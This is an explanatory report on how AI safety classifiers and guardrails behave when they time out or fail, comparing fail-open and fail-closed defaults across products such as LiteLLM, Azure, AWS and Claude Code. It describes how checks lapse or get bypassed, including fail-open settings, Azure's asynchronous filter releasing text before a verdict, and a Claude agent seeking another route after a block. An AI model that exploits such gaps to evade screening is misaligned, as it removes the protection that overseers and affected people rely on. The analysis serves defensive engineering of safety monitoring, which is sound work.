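A gateway can only react to failures it can detect. Fiddler, a company that monitors AI systems, offers checks that connect to the LiteLLM gateway. If LiteLLM can't reach Fiddler, the default is to block the request. If LiteLLM reaches Fiddler but one of Fiddler's detectors times out or breaks, the default is to let the request through. LiteLLM's own setting presumably doesn't apply in that case, because Fiddler did respond. Fiddler's sample configuration sets both to fail closed, but an operator who copies only the LiteLLM setting would have a check that blocks requests during a network failure and lets them through when a detector times out.

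The configuration file may not match what the software does. Fiddler warns that older versions of LiteLLM silently ignore some of these failure settings. For example, "fail_on_error" has no effect before version 1.91.0.

### Amazon's guardrails

Amazon lets applications call its guardrails as a separate service, and the calling program handles any failed call. MuleSoft's policy waits 5 seconds for a verdict by default, and an operator can set this from 1 to 30 seconds. If no verdict arrives in time, the policy rejects the request unless the operator has selected "Fail Open".

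Calls can fail even when Amazon's service is working normally. AWS's *Quotas* gives a default limit of 1,500 calls a minute, per account and region, for one of its guardrail functions, and warns that the service may reject a sudden burst even below that limit. (MuleSoft's policy uses a different function, so this limit may not apply to it.)

The hypothetical assistant from earlier, with its million requests a day, receives about 694 requests a minute. If the application calls the guardrail once for the prompt and once for the answer, it makes about 1,389 calls a minute on average, just under the limit. Traffic 8% above average would exceed it. Since traffic is rarely even through the day, this assistant would go without some guardrail verdicts at its busiest hours every day, even without an outage.

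Some product announcements describe only what happens when a check works. Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* explains how Cloudflare's own screening for AI traffic flags or blocks harmful prompts, but doesn't mention what happens if the screening model fails to respond.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its auto mode, a classifier reviews actions that the user would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic has made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Anthropic says a separate check in auto mode scans what Claude reads for hostile instructions. The outage rules below apply to the classifier that reviews actions.

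When the classifier gives no verdict, auto mode doesn't approve the action. Anthropic distinguishes several causes, because they call for different responses:

| What went wrong | What auto mode does | Can a retry help? |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier is overloaded, rate-limited, too slow or unreachable | Denies the action and names the cause if it can | Usually |
| The classifier's answer is unreadable | Denies the action | Usually |
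| Another safety check rejects the classifier's request | Denies the action and tells Claude that this is not a judgment about it | No |
| The conversation is too long for the classifier | Asks the user, or doesn't run the action if no user is present | Only once the conversation is shorter |
| A script changed the action after the review | Denies the action | Yes, through a new review |

The last case arises when a command changes after the classifier has approved it. Programmers can install scripts, called hooks, that alter commands before they run. The earlier approval doesn't cover the altered command, which needs its own review.

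One safety check can also disable another. To judge an action, the classifier reads part of the conversation. If something in the conversation triggers a filter on Anthropic's interface, the filter rejects the classifier's request, and retrying gets the same result. Before version 2.1.225, Claude Code gave Claude the same message for this failure as when the classifier blocks an action. That was a problem because Claude normally responds to a block by trying another way to do the task. Claude Code now tells Claude to move on to other tasks.

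When a service fails closed, some routine faults can block every action it checks. Before Claude Code version 2.1.216, an expired login caused auto mode to deny every action it checked until the login was refreshed. Claude Code now refreshes the login and retries once. On Amazon's cloud, if the customer's account lacks permission to use the classifier model, every reviewed action fails until someone grants that permission.

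Anthropic has since moved the classifier to its own servers by default. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a personal blog post, dates the change to 19 September 2026. With server-side review, Claude Code sometimes makes Claude wait before trying again, and it stops the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. Before version 2.1.280, it denied each action immediately and never stopped the turn, so an agent could keep proposing actions that could not run.

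Stopping a task is harder to get right when nobody is supervising it. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Error reference*, an unattended run ended if the conversation grew too long for the classifier, because a retry could not succeed. In the current version, the unchecked action doesn't run and the rest of the task continues. This preserves the work already done, but whoever reads the result needs to know if a step was skipped.

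Auto mode has one documented exception that fails open. Claude can hand part of a task to a subagent, a second agent that reports back when it finishes. The classifier reviews each of the subagent's actions as it happens, then the whole history at the end. If another safety check rejects the request for this final review, Claude Code returns the results anyway, with a warning that nobody has reviewed the work and that Claude should treat it as untrusted. The exception is limited because the classifier has already reviewed the individual actions, but Claude still has to heed the warning.

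Users can also turn off nearly all permission prompts and safety checks with a mode called "bypassPermissions", which Anthropic advises using only in isolated environments. The mode has to be enabled when starting a session, so a programmer blocked by a classifier outage would have to restart the session to use it.

### What strict blocking would have cost PolicyGuard

*PolicyGuard*'s design blocks a prompt whenever the classifier's answer isn't valid JSON, a standard format for structured data. In the main test, 93 of 927 answers weren't valid JSON, but the researchers used a fallback parser to recover decisions from them instead of blocking all 93 prompts.

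The system wrongly blocked 17 of the 559 prompts it should have allowed, or 3%. If invalid answers were as common for these prompts as for the rest, strict blocking would have raised that figure to about 13%. Most of the wrongly blocked prompts would then have been blocked because the classifier's answer was badly formatted, not because it mistook them for confidential data.

Blocking unreadable answers can cause false alarms, and how many depends heavily on the model. With the same instructions, Llama 3.1 8B returned valid JSON 84.5% of the time, while Ministral 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 always did. Blocking unreadable answers from those two would have added no false alarms in this test, although both missed more confidential prompts than the main classifier did.

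Half of the main classifier's answers arrived within 0.67 seconds and 95% within 2.4 seconds, so requests should rarely reach the ten-second limit while the service is working normally. If the service hangs, each programmer waits the full ten seconds and then gets a refusal.

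## Why do response-time limits push toward failing open?

A programmer may tolerate *PolicyGuard*'s ten-second limit, but someone chatting with an assistant would take ten seconds of silence for a fault. Operators of chat products therefore give each safety check much less time, so a check that is merely slow counts as failed. Much of the pressure toward failing open arises because users see an error each time a slow check fails closed but notice nothing when it fails open.

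### How slowness becomes a missing verdict

Users judge an assistant's speed partly by its time to first token, the delay between sending a message and seeing the first piece of the answer. A blocking input check must finish before the model starts, so it adds its whole duration to that delay. In tests reported in *ADTGuard* (2026), a paper on a safeguard that works while the model is writing, an unguarded model took about 104 milliseconds to produce its first token from a 1,000-token prompt. A one-second input check would make that model's users wait more than ten times as long.

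Operators can set a latency budget, the share of the total response time that a check may use. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a classifier for AI agents, sets the budget at a fixed fraction of the application's response time, which works out to under 100 ms for 90% of calls. Engineers state such targets as percentiles because the average can be low even when some calls are very slow. Tail latency is the response time of the slowest 1% or 0.1% of calls. A call may be this slow because it queued behind a long prompt or because its server was busy with maintenance.

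When a check exceeds the timeout, the calling program gets no verdict, just as if the classifier had crashed. When *Persona Guardrail*'s classifier received five requests a second, 99% of calls finished within 77 ms. That time rose to 100 ms at about 30 requests a second and 104 ms at 50. At about 30 requests a second, a program with a 100 ms timeout would therefore lose about 1% of its verdicts even with the classifier working normally. The real loss would probably be higher, because these measurements leave out network time.

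### Forty checks in one session

An agent may need a check on every action it takes, so small failure rates add up. Suppose that 1% of calls exceed the timeout, that slow calls are independent of each other, and that a session makes 40 checks. All 40 verdicts arrive in time with probability 0.99^40, or about 67%. The share of sessions with at least one missing verdict is therefore

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%

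Cutting the rate of late calls to 0.1% lowers this to about 4%. Longer sessions do worse:

| Calls that exceed the timeout | Sessions of 40 checks with a missing verdict | Sessions of 200 checks with a missing verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 2% |

A system that fails open leaves at least one step unscreened in 33% of sessions, and one that fails closed interrupts the same share of sessions with an error.

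An unscreened step does harm only if it happened to be harmful, and nearly all the other steps were checked, whereas an interruption always reaches a user, who has usually done nothing wrong. An operator who sees a third of all sessions break will want to fix it quickly, especially after promising customers a certain level of availability. Switching the default to fail open may take one line of configuration and makes the errors disappear, although the same number of verdicts is still missing.

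The alternative is a much more reliable check. To keep interruptions to 1% of sessions with 40 checks each, the check can miss its time limit on only about one call in 4,000.

Slow calls aren't independent, because overloads and outages make them cluster. If the same 1% of verdicts were lost in one daily outage of about 14 minutes, only a little over 1% of short sessions would be affected, but those sessions could lose every verdict. For a system that fails open, this may be worse than scattered losses, because a user could finish an entire harmful task unscreened. The estimate also assumes that nobody is deliberately slowing the check.

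### Choosing the timeout

A longer timeout doesn't delay calls that finish early. *Gate AI* (2026), in which the makers of a commercial screening service report their own measurements, shows how much this can matter. The service's first stage settles about 90% of requests, and the rest need a second, slower analysis. Half of all verdicts arrived within 53 ms and 90% within 60 ms, but reaching 95% took 571 ms. The slowest call took 699 ms. These figures imply the following losses:

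| Timeout | Verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| 100 ms | About 10% |
| 600 ms | Between 1% and 5% |
| 650 ms | Between 0.1% and 1% |
| 700 ms | None in the measurements |

With a timeout of 100 ms, more than 98% of 40-check sessions would be missing at least one verdict. Raising the timeout to 700 ms would prevent nearly all of these losses, and 90% of calls would take no longer than before. The timeout should therefore differ from the response-time target. This service would meet a target of 100 ms for 90% of calls, but an operator who also used 100 ms as the timeout would lose a tenth of the verdicts.

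The tenth lost to a short timeout is also skewed toward doubtful requests, since the first stage presumably passes on the ones it can't classify confidently. If the system fails open, harmful requests would then go unscreened more often than harmless ones, as they did with gpt-oss-20b's refusals to classify.

Long timeouts cause long delays when the check is completely down, because every call waits for the full limit. In a system that fails open, 40 checks in a row at 700 ms each would add 28 seconds to a session, and 40 at ten seconds each would add almost seven minutes. A program can avoid this with a circuit breaker, which stops calling a check after several failures in a row and retries it occasionally. While the breaker is blocking calls, no request gets a verdict, so the system's default, open or closed, applies to all of them.

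*Gate AI*'s measurements leave out newly started servers and sudden bursts of traffic, both of which would make the slowest responses even slower. An operator should base its timeout on measurements taken during its own busy periods.

### When a retry helps

If a call fails because of a random fault on one server, a second attempt will probably succeed. If 1% of attempts fail independently, both attempts fail 0.01% of the time, and the share of 40-check sessions with a missing verdict falls from 33% to 0.4%.

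A retry helps little if the request itself is slow to check. Suppose an operator splits a 700 ms time limit into two 350 ms attempts. Based on *Gate AI*'s figures, both attempts would time out on most requests that need the second stage, although a single 700 ms attempt would have succeeded.

Retries can also make an overload worse, as *FailureAtlas* warns. Suppose a classifier can handle 1,000 calls a second but receives 1,100. If the calling programs resend the 100 that failed, the classifier receives 1,200 calls in the next second, then 1,300, although the number of users hasn't changed. It may also spend time on calls the sender has already abandoned, which leaves less capacity for the rest.

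Programs can limit the damage by waiting longer before each new attempt, adding a random delay so that they don't all retry at once, and capping the total number of retries. They can also send a second copy of a request to a different server without waiting for the first to fail. If they do this only when the first copy has taken longer than 95% of calls usually take, the extra copies add about 5% to the normal load. During an overload, though, nearly every call takes that long, so programs need to stop sending copies.

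### What the user waits for

An operator can hide much of a check's delay by running the check at the same time as the model. Ways of doing this differ in what the user waits for and in what the system can release before the check finishes.

| Arrangement | What the user waits for | What can escape before the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Serial: the input check finishes before the model starts | The check, then the model | Nothing |
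| Parallel: the input check and model run together, and the system holds the answer | The slower of the two | No text, but an agent may already have used a tool |
| Complete answer: the output check reads it all at the end | The whole answer, then the check | No text |
| Buffered stream: the output check reads one chunk at a time | The first chunk and its check | No unchecked chunk, though an earlier chunk may turn out to be harmful in context |
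| Asynchronous: the system shows text at once and checks it later | No check | All the text written before the verdict arrives |

*SentGuard* (2026), a design that checks answers sentence by sentence, gives formulas for the total time. In these formulas, N is the number of tokens in the answer, v is the model's speed in tokens per second, M is the number of chunks and D is the time for one check.

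- Checking the complete answer once takes N/v + D.
- Pausing the model to check each chunk takes N/v + M × D.
- Checking each chunk while the model writes the next takes N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D. Here Δ is the extra time a check needs after the model has finished the next chunk, or zero if the check finishes first.

*SentGuard* calls the last arrangement asynchronous. In the terms used here it is blocking, because the system holds each chunk until its verdict arrives.

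The average answer in *SentGuard*'s tests had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 ms. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second, so each chunk takes 200 ms and the answer takes 3.2 seconds. The second column of times shows what would happen if an overload slowed each check to 300 ms.

| Arrangement | First text appears (36 ms per check) | Answer complete (36 ms per check) | Answer complete (300 ms per check) |
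|---|---|---|---|
| Check the complete answer | 3.24 s | 3.24 s | 3.5 s |
| Pause for each chunk | 0.24 s | 3.78 s | 8 s |
| Check while the model writes on | 0.24 s | 3.24 s | 5 s |

In normal conditions, checking while the model writes gives the user text early and adds almost no total time. The advantage shrinks once a check takes longer than the model takes to write a chunk, which can happen because the check slows down or the model speeds up. At 500 tokens a second, the model would write each chunk in 20 ms, and even the 36 ms check would fall behind.

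*Predict, Don't React* (2026) makes the same comparison for single tokens by dividing the check's time by the model's time per token. If the ratio is below one, the verdict arrives in time for the system to withhold the next token. In these measurements, Llama3-70B took 99.2 ms per token and the smaller Llama3-8B took 9.8 ms. A 50 ms check would finish before the larger model's next token, but the smaller model would generate about five tokens in that time.

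Even a check that keeps up with the model's output can only judge what has been written so far. A first paragraph about laboratory equipment may look harmless until the second explains what to make with it, and by then the user has read the first.

### Text that arrives before its verdict

By default, Azure buffers text until its filter has approved each chunk. With the asynchronous filter, it sends each token immediately and reports violations later. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the report arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is roughly 170 English words, or five seconds of output at 50 tokens a second.

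Microsoft's sample shows such a delay. A user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude", and the model starts writing. The stream stops when the filter flags protected text in a stretch of almost 1,000 characters that the system has already sent. The filter worked as designed, but the user had already received most of the text it was meant to withhold.

Sending each token before the filter's verdict arrives is a partial fail-open, even when nothing is broken. A system that failed open with a timeout of zero would do the same. The late verdict can still stop the rest of the answer, which limits the exposure as long as the filter keeps running. Microsoft recommends that applications remove flagged text from the screen, but this doesn't help if the user has already copied it or another program has acted on it.

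Azure also reports how far its filter has read, in a field called "check_offset". An application could compare this with the amount of text it has received and end the stream if the gap grew well beyond 1,000 characters. Without such a rule, the whole answer could get through if the filter stalled.

Microsoft recommends the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode where speed is critical and the application has other protections. It warns that text flagged late may fall outside its commitment to protect customers against copyright claims. In October 2024, Microsoft offered the asynchronous mode only as a preview, to customers it had approved for modified filtering, but the mode is now available to all customers.

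Some developers may choose Azure's asynchronous filter simply because their application feels slow. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the popular programming toolkit AI SDK, addresses the complaint that Azure's text arrives slowly and in big chunks. The default filter produces these chunks when it holds text for checking. The page lists switching the filter from "Default" to "Asynchronous Filter" among the solutions users have reported.

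### How fast current checks are

Published times for a single verdict range from about 20 ms to more than a second. Much of the difference depends on whether the guard model writes anything before its verdict. *Persona Guardrail*'s classifier produces a single token, allow or block. *Protect* (2025) gives its label before its explanation, so the calling program can act without waiting for the explanation. The guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) writes a case for the prompt being safe and a case for its being unsafe, then weighs them and decides, which takes about ten times as long as answering directly. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025), by Kumar, Birur and colleagues at a company that sells guardrails, reports that using a language model as the judge usually takes five to ten times as long as using a classifier.

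*DeepContext* (2026) calls latency the primary constraint on guardrails in production. It reports 19 ms per turn for its own system and 1,430 ms for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, which it describes as unusable for real-time chat. In *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard*, Arora (2025) measured a delay of 1 to 1.5 seconds in his own deployment and questioned whether modern models need a separate guard at all.

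| Check | Time to verdict | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepContext* | 19 ms on average | Developers' own figure, per turn |
| *SentGuard* | 36 ms on average | Per sentence chunk, on replayed answers |
| *Gate AI* | 53 ms median, 612 ms for the slowest 1% | Makers' own figures, on warm servers without bursts |
| *Protect* | 65 ms median for text, 107 ms for images | Time to the label only |
| *Persona Guardrail* | 77 to 104 ms for the slowest 1% | One accelerator, 5 to 50 requests a second, no network time |
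| Dual-hypothesis guard | 664 ms on average, against 67 ms for a guard that doesn't reason | 500 prompts on one NVIDIA H100 chip |
| Qwen3Guard | 1,000 to 1,500 ms | Arora's deployment |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 1,430 ms on average | Measured for *DeepContext*, per turn |

These tests used different prompts and hardware, so their results can't be used to rank the products. Most also report only an average or a median, which is little help in choosing a timeout. For example, *Gate AI* reports a mean of 104 ms, but about nine in ten of its requests finish within 60 ms and most of the rest take more than half a second.

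Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026) is a more uniform comparison but has the same gap. It timed guard models on the same 450 prompts. Artificial Analysis, which evaluates AI models, produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guard models were among those tested, but says it carried out the analysis independently. It timed all but one of the models on its own powerful NVIDIA servers. The exception was OpenAI's moderation service, which it called over the internet, so that model's time includes a network delay and the other models' times do not.

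Artificial Analysis discarded 20 warm-up calls for each model and then sent one request at a time, so its test excluded queueing, which causes many of the slowest responses in a busy service. It reports only average delays, and with 450 prompts, the slowest 1% is only four or five calls, too few to say much about it. It also tested only checks on input prompts, whose delay an operator can often hide by running them while the model works, and it notes that checks on answers may require buffering.

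Some measurements show how much safety checks slow the whole assistant. *ADTGuard* raised the time to first token, including its first decision, from 104 to 127 ms on a 1,000-token prompt, and lengthened a complete 512-token answer from 9.6 to 10.8 seconds. On a 128-token prompt, it nearly doubled the time to first token. An AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's developer site reports that the first layer of guardrails added about half a second on average and raised the detection of policy violations from 75% to 83%. Further layers brought detection close to 99% with little extra delay.

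### Anthropic's staged classifiers

Anthropic has greatly reduced the computation its classifiers need by examining most traffic only lightly. Its original Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for help with weapons of mass destruction among other harms, added 23.7% to the computation needed for an answer, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The replacement adds about 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

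In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced separate input and output checks with one classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which passed on only about 10% of traffic. In the final version, a linear probe does the first screening. The probe computes a weighted sum of activations that the main model has already produced, so it adds almost no computation.

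| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100%) | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a combined score | 3.5% | 0.005 |

The system that used the least compute was also the hardest to break, although the testing effort varied between systems. These figures measure compute, not response time. A second stage that uses little compute can still delay a request if it has a queue.

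Staging also changes the effect of an outage. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system for a month in a shadow deployment, where it scored live traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. For an assistant with a million requests a day, that is about 55,000 requests reaching the second stage and 500 refusals.

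Suppose the second stage is down for a day. If the system fails closed on the requests the probe sent to it, it refuses 55,000 requests, about one-eighteenth of the million it would refuse with a single classifier. If it fails open on them, it lets through the 500 or so that it would normally have refused. Failing closed therefore still refuses 110 requests for each one that the working system would have stopped.

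A third option is to fall back on the probe alone, since the final score already combines its score with the second classifier's. The operator could set a stricter threshold for this than the one for sending requests to the second classifier. In a test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe alone did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

A probe is also less likely to fail to return a verdict, since it makes no network call and the activations it reads exist whenever the model is running. But only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a customer who reaches a model through a vendor's interface has to use an outside check, which can time out.

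### Do faster checks remove the dilemma?

Faster checks make failing closed more practical. If a check almost always finishes within 50 ms, an operator can set the timeout at 500 ms and very few checks will time out. Checking chunks before release then adds little delay for the user, which weakens the case for the asynchronous mode.

A faster check reduces late verdicts but doesn't prevent crashes or expired keys. A fast check can also become slow under load, as the one in *Persona Guardrail* did between 5 and 50 requests a second. Adding servers helps, but an operator who runs fewer servers because the check is faster will have the same queues as before.

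Operators may also run more checks when each one is faster. If a check takes 50 ms instead of 500, they can practically run it on every tool call instead of once per message, and a session that had 40 checks may have 200. If 0.1% of verdicts arrive late, the share of sessions with at least one missing verdict would rise from 4% to 18%.

The check may be fast partly because it reads limited context. *Persona Guardrail* measured its response times with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and an agent's history can be much longer. An operator who needs the check to read the full history should expect a longer delay, and should measure the slowest response times again with full-length sessions before setting the timeout.

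## When is each default the less harmful one?

Even a fast, well-run check will sometimes return no verdict. An operator can compare failing open with failing closed by estimating the average harm each causes per affected request.

### The cost of one missing verdict

The estimate needs five quantities:

- p is the share of affected requests that are harmful.
- m is the chance that the model complies with a harmful request.
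- r is the share of harmful requests that the check would have caught if it had been working.
- H is the average harm when the model complies with a harmful request.
- B is the average cost of refusing a harmless request.

A system that fails closed refuses harmless requests, which costs (1 − p) × B on average. A system that fails open permits harm that the check would have prevented, which costs p × m × r × H. Failing closed is therefore cheaper when

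p × m × r × H > (1 − p) × B

The formula includes r because a refusal often only postpones a request. People try again when the service is back, and the check then catches a share r of the harmful attempts. If harmful users never came back, failing closed would prevent all the harm and the formula would not need r.

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, the model complies with a tenth of harmful requests, and the check catches 90% of them. Failing closed then does less harm than failing open only if H, the harm from one harmful answer, is more than about 111,000 times B, the harm from refusing one benign request. If a refusal wastes one minute of a user's time, H must be greater than the harm of wasting about 1,850 hours, or roughly a working year. An answer that helps someone commit a murder is far above that threshold, while a crude joke is far below it.

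If attackers notice the outage and p rises to 0.01, the threshold falls to about 1,100 times B, or 18 hours. If the hypothetical assistant's check is down completely, one person with a script could raise p that far by adding seven harmful requests a minute to its usual 694.

The choice of B matters just as much. The break-even harm is about $1,100 if a refusal costs one cent in lost revenue, but $3.3 million if a user loses an hour of work worth $30. An operator also has to count other people's losses, both from failing open and from failing closed. An operator that counts its own lost revenue but ignores the harm to victims will always prefer to fail open.

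### Where the estimate can go wrong

Operators rarely know p, because a working check shows only how much traffic it flags, including false alarms. A check with *PolicyGuard*'s false positive rate of 3% would flag about 3% of traffic even if only 0.01% were harmful, so an operator who used the flagged share as p would overestimate it by a factor of about 300. Operators can also underestimate p, because it refers only to the requests affected by the failure. Some checks fail to return a verdict more often on attacks than on ordinary prompts, as gpt-oss-20b did, and p is then higher than the harmful share of normal traffic.

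H is hard to estimate because a few very large harms can account for most of the average. Suppose that one harmful request in 10,000 does harm worth 10 billion times B and the rest do harm worth 100 times B. The average is about a million times B, well above the threshold of 111,000. But an operator who reviewed 1,000 past cases would have a 90% chance of finding none of the worst kind. In that case, the operator would estimate H at 100 times B and fail open.

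Multiplying m by r assumes that the model and the check fail independently, which may not be true. For example, out of 1,000 harmful requests, the model might comply with 100 and the check might catch 900. If their failures are independent, the check catches 90 of the 100 requests that the model would comply with. But a disguised prompt that gets past the model may also get past the check. In the extreme case, the check misses exactly those 100 requests, so losing it does no extra harm. If it catches half of them, the break-even harm rises to about 200,000 times B. An operator can measure the overlap by giving the model harmful test prompts with the check switched off, then running the check on the prompts the model answered.

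Refusing everyone because a check is missing also makes less sense if the check is weak, since it wouldn't have caught much anyway. Kumar and colleagues cite an evaluation in which moderation systems based on language models caught as little as 43.1% of real violations. At that rate, the break-even harm is about 232,000 times B.

Irreversible harm is a reason to fail closed. In *PolicyGuard*'s setting, m is effectively 1 because the leak happens as soon as the prompt reaches the outside model, and nobody can undo it. The classifier stopped 96.5% of the prompts it should have stopped. If one prompt in 1,000 contains confidential data (a hypothetical figure), failing closed does less harm than failing open when a leak is more than about 1,035 times as harmful as a refusal. If each refusal wastes one minute, that threshold is about 17 hours of work per leak. Replacing a leaked password and finding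 out who used it could easily take longer.

The Coder Cafe's *Fail Open Fail Closed* describes a data center service that validates disruptive actions such as rebooting a machine. If a system it depends on is unavailable, the service rejects the request. The machine keeps running, and someone can reboot it later.

### What availability targets reward

Operators often promise customers that a service will be available for a certain share of the time. At 99.9%, it can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. AWS's *Availability* distinguishes hard dependencies, whose failure stops the service, from soft dependencies, whose failure the application can compensate for. The availability of a service with independent hard dependencies is the product of those dependencies' availabilities.

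A check that fails closed is a hard dependency. If the model and the check are each available 99.9% of the time, the assistant is available for

0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.8%

of the time, which means about 86 minutes of outage in 30 days. If the check fails open, the outage stays at 43 minutes, and the assistant runs unscreened for about another 43. With four such checks, all failing closed, the total outage would be about three and a half hours.

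These figures assume that the outages don't overlap much. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* notes that real workloads typically don't follow the theoretical ceiling. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) write in *The Calculus of Service Availability* that failures of separate components are always correlated to some degree. If the model and the check share a data center and go down together, the check adds little downtime. Few requests go unscreened either, since the model isn't answering any.

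Treynor and colleagues, who describe practice at Google, recommend that a critical dependency be ten times as reliable as the service that needs it. A check with 99.99% availability that fails closed would add only about four minutes a month to the assistant's downtime. If a dependency can't meet that standard, they recommend reducing its effect on the service, and they list failing open as one way to do so. This advice is sensible for most software, but a safety check that fails open keeps the service available by removing the protection whenever the check is down.

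An error budget, the amount of failure a target permits, strengthens this incentive. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on managing large services, measures availability as the share of requests that succeed. If failures use up the budget, the team halts new releases and works on reliability.

The hypothetical assistant handles 30 million requests in 30 days, so a target of 99.9% allows it 30,000 errors. If it loses 2% of its verdicts and fails closed, it produces 20,000 errors a day and uses up the month's error budget in a day and a half. If it fails open, the same 20,000 requests count as successes and use none of the budget. Developers who want to release a new feature therefore have a reason to prefer failing open, even if they haven't considered safety. An error count based on status codes would also treat Azure's unfiltered answers as successes.

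An operator can count unscreened answers as failures when it measures availability. This fits AWS's definition of "available for use", which is performing the agreed function successfully, if that function includes screening. The operator could also set a separate limit on unscreened requests. If the limit were 3,000 in 30 days, an assistant losing 20,000 verdicts a day would reach it in under four hours, and the team would have to repair the check before releasing anything else.

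Google also treats some errors as more serious than others. *Embracing Risk* compares two faults in an application that stores contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers should fix the fault quickly while the service keeps running. If the application shows one user's private contacts to another, taking the whole service down is appropriate.

### When an outage is itself dangerous

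Failing closed can also hurt people. Someone thinking about suicide may be talking to an assistant at night because nobody else is awake. A clinician may be checking a dose, or an emergency call center may be using an assistant to translate for a caller. For these users, a refusal could do far more harm than a minute's delay.

The formula can account for them through B, which is also an average. Suppose a person normally loses one minute when a harmless request is refused, but one such refusal in 100,000 causes a loss of a million minutes, or nearly two years of life. B then rises from 1 minute to 11, and the break-even harm in the first example rises from about 111,000 minutes to 1.2 million. Rare but severe losses can therefore dominate either side of the comparison.

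Reliability engineers recognize that some services need unusual protection from outages. Treynor and colleagues argue that most users can't tell 99.99% availability from 100%, but make exceptions for pacemakers and antilock brakes. In *Thinking about Availability in Large Service Infrastructures*, Mogul, Isaacs and Welch (2017) observe that few people consider Snapchat life-critical, but failures of systems such as Healthcare.gov, the US health insurance marketplace, have had real consequences.

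One reply is that nobody should depend on an ordinary assistant in an emergency. A model with 99.9% availability is down for almost nine hours a year even if its checks never fail. AWS lists telecommunications among the services designed for 99.999%, or about five minutes of downtime a year. A call center that uses an assistant needs a backup for the model's outages, and the same backup would cover outages of the check. This argument is weaker for a person alone at night, who probably hasn't arranged a backup.

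Failing open is also dangerous for someone in crisis. A bad answer could hurt them more than it would hurt most users, and the missing check may be the one that looks for encouragement of self-harm. A fixed message with a crisis line number would avoid both an unscreened answer and a bare error.

The case for failing open is stronger for the clinician. Suppose a hospital's assistant serves only verified staff, one request in 100,000 is an attempt at misuse, and a refusal wastes 30 minutes. With the same m and r as before, failing closed would be less harmful only if the average harmful answer took away more than about 63 years of life. But this applies only to a check for misuse. For a check that detects dangerous errors in the model's own answers, p is the model's error rate. If 1% of answers are wrong and the check catches 90% of those, the break-even harm is only about 55 hours, and a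 wrong dose can easily do more harm than that. The same hospital might reasonably let its misuse check fail open and its dosage check fail closed.

### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* illustrates the conflict with access control lists, which are rules about who may use a service. If the list fails to load, a system designed for maximum reliability lets everyone in, and one designed for maximum security keeps everyone out. The book advises each organization to decide first on the minimum security it will not give up, and then to make the services that provide that security reliable enough. It doesn't recommend either default for every case.

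The book gives the example of a network that drops low-priority traffic when it is busy. Engineers can mark security traffic so that the network doesn't drop it. An operator of an assistant could similarly reserve servers for its checks, so that a surge in traffic causes rejected requests before it causes missing verdicts. Google also advises making these choices in advance, because people make worse ones under the pressure of an incident.

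*Reliability, Security, and AI Risk*, a set of notes on the book, explains why the goals of reliability and security diverge. Engineers designing for reliability assume that some things will go wrong, while those designing for security have to assume that someone may be causing the failures.

Google faced this choice after its own large outage. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of the affected customers, reproduces Google's report. The fault was in Service Control, which checks that each request to Google's cloud services is authorized and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google added a feature for extra quota checks, but the new code didn't handle errors properly. Rolling it out one region at a time didn't expose the fault, because the code ran only after a particular kind of policy change.

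That change came on 12 June at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, and it contained blank fields by mistake. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields and crashed in every region, then crashed again each time it restarted.

Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40. Most regions then began to recover, but one of the largest, us-central-1, took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Many copies of Service Control restarted there at once, without random delays, and overloaded the database they needed. Google's public status page was also down, so Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began.

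CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages* lists Vertex AI, Google's platform for building with AI models, among the affected products. The outage also spread to other companies. Cloudflare (2025) reported that its own services failed for two hours and 28 minutes because a storage system that many of them relied on ran partly on an outside cloud provider. One of those services, Access, which controls who can log in to a company's internal applications, failed closed. Cloudflare's *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025) reports that Access refused every login that depended on a user's identity.

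Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it could still serve requests if one check broke. This makes good sense for quotas. If quota checks stop for an hour, some customers will exceed their share, but Google can bill or restrict them later. Refusing every request stops a large part of the internet. In the formula, H is small and B is very large.

The argument doesn't apply to authorization, which Service Control also checks. If that check failed open, strangers might be able to read a customer's private data, and no later correction would make the data private again. Google's published plan doesn't specify which checks will fail open. Isolating the checks is useful whichever default each one gets, because a mistake in quota code would no longer disable authorization.

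For an AI assistant, failing open is reasonable for a check that limits how many images a user can generate, because the operator can repair any damage afterward and attackers gain little from an outage. Failing open is much harder to defend for a check that blocks help with weapons, because attackers would have a strong reason to exploit the outage and the operator can't take back an answer.

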